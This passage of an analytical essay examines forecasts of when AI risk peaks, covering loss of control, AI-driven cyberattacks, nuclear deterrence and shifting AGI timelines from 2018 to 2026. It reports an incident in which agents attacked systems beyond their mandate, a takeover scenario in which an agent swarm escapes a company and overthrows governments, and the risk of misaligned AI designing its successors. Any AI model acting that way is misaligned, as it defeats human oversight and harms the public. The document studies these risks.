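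There is good evidence that the agencies overcorrected in one respect for their underestimates in the 1960s. In 1989 the CIA found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. In 1975, for example, the agencies expected it to replace more than 90% of its missiles and bombers within ten years, and it replaced less than 60%. The CIA concluded that this was partly because analysts had based their forecasts on the rapid build-up of the late 1960s, which the agencies had underestimated at the time. The Soviet Union never came near that pace again.

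Overcorrection explains the error about accuracy less well. Garthoff suggests that analysts may have been compensating for underestimating Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, but Podvig's records show that they were already overestimating it in 1974. That year they put the CEP of the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs at about 470 metres, when it was really 650–700 metres.

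## When AI is said to be most dangerous

People who predict when AI will be dangerous usually say when a capability may arrive and how it could cause a disaster, but not when the danger will pass. They rarely have anything like the US schedule for new missiles, which let proponents of the "window of vulnerability" give it a closing date. Forecasters have put dates on three dangers in particular: AI systems that humans can no longer control, cyberattacks that outpace defences, and an AI lead that lets one country disarm another's nuclear forces.

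### AI that builds better AI

The AI Futures Project expects the danger to rise sharply once AI can take over AI research. Its threshold is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A SAR could design better AI systems, which could design better ones still, a process called recursive self-improvement. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028.

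The danger also depends on the claim that companies are not on track to align a SAR, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The group fears that if companies let a misaligned SAR design its successors, people will be in an extremely bad position to correct the problem later.

The group doesn't say when the danger would end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo's proposal for such an agreement, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The period of danger does end in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, but only because the disaster happens. 80,000 Hours describes the scenario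 as running from human-level AI by 2027 to an AI takeover by 2030.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has given an even more urgent warning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he confirmed that he meant a risk of AI taking over within 6–12 months, and put it at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) made this sound like a precise estimate. Christiano thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if they did not slow down.

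Christiano did not predict a takeover in 6–12 months, and his numbers make one unlikely. His phrase is also looser than the headline, because 6% is closer to 10% than to 1%. His two figures can't be combined to give a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, because the one-third assumes that developers do not slow down, while the 10% allows that they might.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises Christiano's scenario. In the scenario, a swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet and overthrow the government. Häggström adds that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

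Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security. Otherwise, he argues, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary might steal its work and race ahead. He thinks the fix would take months, possibly 6–12, which is as long as the period in which he already sees a severe risk. Better security would make it easier to slow down, but it would not solve alignment. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

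The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, discussed this plan in October 2025 and called the period of rapid improvement "crunch time". The plan requires the safety work to happen when the danger is greatest. According to Wilbin, AI companies said they would redirect resources to alignment and security, but none had committed a specific share of their AI labour. Competition could make it very hard to redirect enough.

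Other forecasters expect slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Some sceptics object that AI is much less useful in their own jobs than these forecasts suggest. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities that a worker needs, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

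The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he distinguishes three dates: when AI gains an ability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), and when a takeover becomes visible. He considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027. The distinction matters for dating a window because people could lose their last chance to prevent a disaster well before they see any harm.

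### Sixty to ninety days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6–12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

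That was in September 2026. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and outlined a law to slow it down. Part of the law would require a company to wait, initially for perhaps 60–90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining (the main early stage of training) by at least six weeks.

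Lifland estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, because research would continue, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. All these figures are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. He also wants a much longer slowdown, but he supports waiting periods, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they would achieve.

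Nitze's group wanted to push the danger date back by building up defences faster, whereas Amodei would slow the growth of the threat so that safety work can catch up. Lifland estimates that the proposed wait would gain two to five months, far less than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. However, an agency could extend the wait, and the law would also require risk assessments and outside testing.

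The wait would delay TED-AI by more than it delayed SAR, so the time between them would grow by perhaps one and a half to three months. If the danger begins with SAR, the wait would lengthen the dangerous period as well as the time to prepare. The wait could still be worthwhile, because if the period became 30% longer but the hazard rate halved, the total hazard would fall by about a third.

How long one country can wait depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Waiting an extra year could use up that lead if China did not slow down too. Amodei calls for talks with China and continued export controls, but he rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland favours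 pausing as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take, which neither can measure.

### Attackers before defenders

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described a danger that has already begun. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap AI models to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more persistently. The agency thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

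Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had explained in September why attackers would benefit first. An attempted break-in either works or fails, so an AI agent gets clear feedback and can try again. A defender works on live systems, where a faulty patch can cause the same outage as an attack, and it is often hard to tell whether a defence has worked. A human therefore has to weigh each action. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's view that reliable automated defence "will take time, effort, and research", though Chismon did not say how much time.

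*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" in the long run, because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but that they will have to invest to use it. This is compatible with Chismon's warning about the short term. Together, the two forecasts come closer to describing a danger window than the claims about loss of control do, because they give a start and a reason to expect the danger to recede. The NCSC also thinks AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, but this date, the only later one it gives, marks neither the peak nor the end of the danger.

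Some theory supports the idea that attackers gain first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both invest little, extra investment by both tends to help the attackers, but at high levels it helps the defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this reversal matters only if organisations invest in defence. A large technology company might become safer while a small business with old software became more exposed, so the window could close at different times for different organisations.

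In other fields, the window of danger may not close at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a weaker AI model helping someone design a toxic agent that even a much better model cannot easily find a cure for. In such a case, better AI would not automatically restore the defender's advantage.

Some cybersecurity writers also use "window" to mean the time left to prepare, which is almost the opposite of a danger window. *The Defender's Window*, by LRQA, a consultancy with an interest in the subject, describes 12–18 months in which institutions can strengthen their defences "before it closes". A reader who saw only the phrase "12–18-month window" could easily mistake this deadline for a forecast that the danger will be over by then.

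### A lead that threatens nuclear deterrence

The Scowcroft Commission was reassured by the fact that the submarines and many of the bombers would survive an attack on American silos. AI might eventually remove that reassurance. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large AI lead could become able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering devastating retaliation. He thinks cost now prevents this, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived.

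His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with what an opponent must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so it is cheaper to add missiles than to stop them. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the defender would have the advantage, but that would require a hundredfold cut in its cost. He forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only make the two weapons cost the same.

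His evidence for a tenfold cut is also incomplete. At two rocket companies he examined, research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper because their prices include a lot of engineering and testing.

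The threatened country could build more weapons, seek a treaty or try to disrupt its rival's AI programme. Pimpale doubts that building more would work for long if the leader could counter each new weapon more cheaply. The leader would gain little from a treaty, and attacks on data centres could start a war. He gives no date by which any of these would end the danger.

The danger could peak before the mid-2030s. Leaders who expect to lose their deterrent could put missiles on higher alert or attack AI facilities while they still can. As with the Soviet alarm of the early 1980s, fear of a future first strike could create danger before anyone can carry one out.

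### Warnings without a closing date

These claims differ greatly in urgency, but none of them has a closing date:

| Danger | When it is expected to begin | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (Lifland and colleagues) | With SAR, probably in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | Knowing with high confidence how to align such AI |
| Loss of control (Christiano) | Already severe over the next 6–12 months | Better security, then alignment |
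| Cyberattacks (NCSC) | Attacks rising since September 2026 | Better basic security and reliable automated defence |
| Loss of nuclear deterrence (Pimpale) | By the mid-2030s, if one country has a large AI lead | More weapons, a treaty or a smaller AI gap |

These forecasts are therefore warnings, not yet danger windows. A warning is enough for someone deciding whether to improve security this year, but justifying a temporary measure that expires after two years also requires some reason to think the third year will be safer. Christiano's figure of about 10% for the coming year would fit either a short peak or a steady 10% a year, which would compound to about 65% over a decade.

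The danger from AI may not have a peak. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that an AI catastrophe could be "accumulative", with disinformation, cyberattacks, economic disruption and other harms gradually weakening societies until an otherwise manageable shock causes a collapse. On this view, the year of the collapse would be a poor guide to when the danger was greatest or when the collapse was easiest to prevent.

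Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI will transform the economy over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. If they are right, societies will have more time to adapt, and any period of high risk should be longer and less intense. This is a good objection to forecasts that depend on AI spreading through the economy, but a weaker one to Christiano's scenario, which starts inside an AI company and does not require anyone else to adopt the technology. In cybersecurity, slow adoption could even increase the danger, because attackers can use new tools immediately while defenders must first check that the tools are safe.

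### The time of perils

Some writers think humanity is in a much longer danger window. The astronomer Carl Sagan called it the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). In this period, a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. He thought some civilisations survive it. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous period, after which people might spread to other planets. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), dated the start of the danger window to the first atomic test in July 1945. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, at one in six over the next century. He put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at one in ten, the highest for any single source.

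Ord expects the period to last no more than a few centuries, because humanity cannot survive such a high risk for long. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. At that rate, the period will probably be short, but it could end in either catastrophe or safety.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, objected in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high present risk does not by itself make it enormously valuable to reduce that risk. If the risk stays high, saving humanity this century mostly gives it the chance to perish in a later one. A simplified version of his model shows how much depends on what happens afterwards. It counts the centuries humanity could expect in total, including this one, if it survives this one:

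| Risk per century | Expected total |
|---|---|
| One in six, indefinitely | 6 centuries |
| One in six this century, then 1% | 100 centuries |
| One in six this century, then 0.01% | 10,000 centuries |
| One in six for ten centuries, then 0.01% | About 1,900 centuries |

Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth 0.06 centuries in the first case and 100 in the third. Someone who believes the larger figure needs a strong reason to expect later risk to stay tiny for thousands of centuries.

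Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall and finds them unconvincing. People may become wiser, but it is unclear why they would become wise enough in time. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but economic growth also produces dangerous technology. Settling other planets would take a long time and might offer little protection from a hostile AI.

A common reply is that well-aligned superintelligence could end the time of perils by helping people prevent pandemics, wars and the construction of dangerous AI. That would be a reason to expect the risk to fall, but it assumes that the hardest part of the AI problem has been solved and that rival AI systems, or the people who control them, do not create new risks.

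Thorstad's objection concerns the value of the distant future, so the case for reducing present dangers remains strong. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average.

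## How AI timelines moved after surprises, 2018–2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, have changed their dates many times. Between 2018 and early 2025 both men brought their forecasts of human-level AI forward by decades. They moved them back by three or four years during 2025, then forward again in 2026. The AI Futures Project reconstructed both series up to January 2026, largely from public statements:

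| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
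| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest medians are much less certain than they look, because the group later guessed them from probabilities Kokotajlo had given for a single date. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. With a constant hazard rate, those probabilities would imply medians of about 2061 and 2047. The ten-point increase therefore moves the median 14 or 20 years earlier, depending on the assumed shape of the rest of the curve.

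The milestone being forecast also changes. Kokotajlo's 2030 date was for the point of no return, which could come before or after the AI itself. His 2027 date, as he described it in November 2023, was for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Lifland's 2060 date was for "transformative AI", a looser concept than TED-AI, the milestone in the 2026 entries. Kokotajlo's drop from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, which ties for his largest, therefore partly reflects a change of milestone. The drop came a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, but the group lists no reason for it.

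Lifland's reasons are better documented. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to go into AI safety. He later took ten years off his median because he had badly underestimated the 2022 benchmark results. He thinks GPT-4 probably explains much of the next move, to 2038. He isn't sure why he then moved to 2035 in mid-2024, except that he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Because he can't remember what caused some of these revisions, it is hard to judge whether they were proportionate.

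### The retreat of 2025

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to 2028 from 2027, where it had been for over two years. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master a set of research benchmarks and then added time for the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Kokotajlo suspected he found this convincing because returns from pretraining had seemed to slow. The *AI 2027* scenario kept its original dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said those dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

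Lifland had been moving the other way. Early versions of the same modelling work and AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, both suggested earlier dates than he expected, which helped bring his median to 2032 in December 2024. By April 2025, his median and Kokotajlo's were three years apart, down from 11 at the start of 2024.

Both then lengthened their timelines. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July because he and his colleagues had corrected their model, and because an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035, based on a replacement model. Unlike the experiment, the corrections revealed a mistake in the forecast and nothing new about AI.

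Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most detailed account of why someone might lengthen their AI timelines in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

AI improved faster than usual in 2025. Greenblatt relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. It doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt was still disappointed, because he had thought that much larger training runs might produce a leap to eight-hour tasks by August, and they hadn't.

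He expected the horizon to double every 170 days, which would put month-long tasks at 80% reliability about four years away. He gave AI a 25% chance of reaching that level by the start of 2028, which would require doublings every 96 days. He then allowed about two more years for AI to automate research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months for it to automate the rest of AI research. Adding his central guesses gives a date around 2032, which fits his near-even odds of AI automating AI research by the start of 2033.

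A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap. Greenblatt answered that GPT-5 had prompted him to write up a year's evidence but was not the main cause of the change in his forecast. The size of the revision supports him. He halved the chance of a very early date but took only five percentage points off a later one, as a forecaster should after ruling out a leap without learning much about the longer trend. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking to Greenblatt.

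### The return of short timelines

The mood reversed within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he described new coding agents as a powerful alien tool. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that experts began to shorten their timelines again just as he finished a video about why they had lengthened them. He credits the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial programming projects without constant help.

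Wiblin also points out that progress had never slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and GPT-5 was on the index's trend. If so, the general pessimism about progress in late 2025 misread the data. That criticism applies less to Greenblatt, who knew that progress was above the old trend and explained why he had expected more.

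In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the changes mainly to coding agents improving faster than the forecasters expected. METR's revised task set showed a faster trend in time horizons, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

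Kokotajlo also lowered the bar. He had thought an AC would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and after seeing Opus 4.6 he decided that one-year tasks would do. To see how much each change matters, suppose that AI can reliably complete one-hour tasks today, that a working year is 2,000 hours, and that the doubling time stays constant:

| Doubling time | Time until three-year tasks | Time until one-year tasks |
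|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling time shortens the forecast by 19 months, and the lower bar shortens it by 9. The group's full model is more complicated, but the comparison suggests that measurements moved Kokotajlo's date more than his impression of one model did. Part of the measured change came from METR's new tasks, though, so it reflects a correction to an old estimate of the pace as well as new progress.

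In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's AC would arrive in 2028. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the group's own figures, AI was speeding up software research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted. This objection is serious because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since passed the prediction.

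By July Wiblin had shortened his own timelines by about a year, but he still saw reasons to expect a longer wait. AI remained poor at messy work. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models finished with about $10,000, while the test's creators thought a good human player could make over $60,000. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had delivered roughly six months of progress in three, but the next model returned to the old trend. Wiblin thought the jump might have come from training an unusually large model. He warned that two data points were too few to settle the question, and that it would not be especially surprising if progress sped up again with the next release.

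### August and the uplift model

In August the group stopped depending on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If uplift is 2, programmers work twice as fast as they would without AI, and the part of the speed-up that comes from AI is 2 − 1 = 1. The simple version of their model assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals:

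time until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 now and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of 5 months. The AI part must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The answer is quite sensitive to current uplift, which nobody has measured well:

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | AC arrives |
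|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Within the 1.04–1.2 range of a METR study | October 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated how much AI helps. Kokotajlo's choice of 2 was a reasonable compromise, but the gap between the two sources changes the forecast by two years.

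The group's full forecasts, which combined uplift, time horizons and company revenue, gave median dates for AC of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's 10–90% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasters described the change since April as slight. They also clarified that their dates assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. Previously, only some of them had tried to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so the August dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

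### METR goes inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, though they thought other factors, such as hiring, had probably mattered more in late 2025.

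The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' were.

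Someone who looked only at public models could still believe, as Wiblin had in July, that Mythos was a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's newer, unreleased models rule this out. METR, which did not test those models itself, was more cautious and thought they made a lasting change more plausible.

Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. It took no payment from Anthropic. One team member had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's independence gives its judgment considerable weight, but the hidden evidence had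 several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic had known much of this for months. In August it stated publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa writes that in a private report, the company gave a central estimate just below twofold and acknowledged that the true speedup might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. So the most important surprise of the autumn had probably already happened inside Anthropic when the AI Futures Project published its August forecast. The November revision partly corrected what outsiders had wrongly believed in August.

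### What a 1.7-fold speed-up implies

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of that much speed-up by November below 4%. The estimate also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

A rough way to get 1.7 is to take the extra pace in METR's main benchmark analysis, 0.9, and attribute 80% of it to AI. That gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The same calculation for METR's other results shows how much depends on the choice of analysis:

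| Benchmark analysis | Pace compared with before | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the result with all developers' models is correct, he was about right and there was little surprise. METR saw other evidence for a figure near two, but forecasters outside METR could not reconstruct that conclusion and were taking it on trust.

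A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress, and only the algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling output with the same computers takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrived at roughly a tenfold speed-up of researchers' work.

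She noted that Anthropic staff reported a figure of about 12. They voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the assumption about computers, arguing in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that extra computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, not for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, if Anthropic had also tripled its computing power for experiments, its researchers would need only three times the labour, so AI would deserve much less of the credit.

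### Seven routes to a date

The forecasters wanted a date for SAR, and they tried several methods, each with its own assumptions:

| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Exponential growth, and accurate reports |
| Extending Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 | No further acceleration |
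| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index, using staff reports | December 2027 | Accurate reports |
| The same, with all the speed-up in the past year | July 2027 | No meaningful automation a year ago |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 | Better software alone can sustain runaway progress |
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | The model is sound despite having missed the speed-up |

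The February date is the most extreme and the least trustworthy. To get it, the forecasters ran their model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's result. This method is sound if the model is right, but they had just found that the model gave that result less than a 4% chance. The remaining runs all have unusual inputs, which may have matched the result for the wrong reason. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date. They did not settle on February and began looking for what was wrong with the model, but they reached no firm conclusion.

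The simpler methods avoid that problem, and most of them ignore further acceleration, which makes their dates conservative in one respect. But they assume current trends will continue all the way to SAR. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

The group settled on 2027 for SAR, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of SAR before 2029. Lifland's August median for AC was January 2030, and SAR is a more demanding milestone, so he must have moved further than Kokotajlo, bringing his SAR date more than two years earlier in under three months. He had already given AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, so the new date was within the range he thought possible.

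Their 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 also depends on a further step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at almost everything. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the further step, because AI may need data and practice in other fields that faster AI research can't supply. METR's findings give them a reason to expect SAR sooner, but much less reason to change their minds about TED-AI. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the findings but grew less comfortable with that position over the following weeks.

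The report hardly surprised Mowshowitz. He had already shortened his timelines a great deal, partly because people inside the companies had been warning that progress was fast, and he changed them only slightly after the report. He thought that anyone who made a large change was probably right to do so but had been wrong beforehand. The size of a revision therefore means little unless we also know the earlier forecast.

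### Forecasters who moved differently

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median forecast in 2020 was that a general AI system was roughly half a century away. By 2025 the median was 2031, and the most likely date was around the end of 2027. This milestone differs from TED-AI because the system has to pass a specific set of tests, including a long conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human.

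AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022, their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date moved to 2047. But the 2023 forecast for when machines could take over every occupation was 2116, nearly 70 years later, although the two questions describe similar abilities. That gap seems to come from the wording of the questions, and it is much larger than the shift of about 13 years that followed a year of surprising progress.

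Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026. The milestones in these forecasts differ, so their dates are only roughly comparable:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025 | General AI that passes a set of tests | 2031 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 |
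| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |

| Lifland, April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2033 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because people made them at different times. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave their dates in 2023, well before the coding agents that changed Lifland's forecast in 2026. But later evidence can't explain the whole gap, because Lifland's median in January 2024 was already 2038, nine years earlier than the researchers' date of 2047 for a roughly similar milestone.

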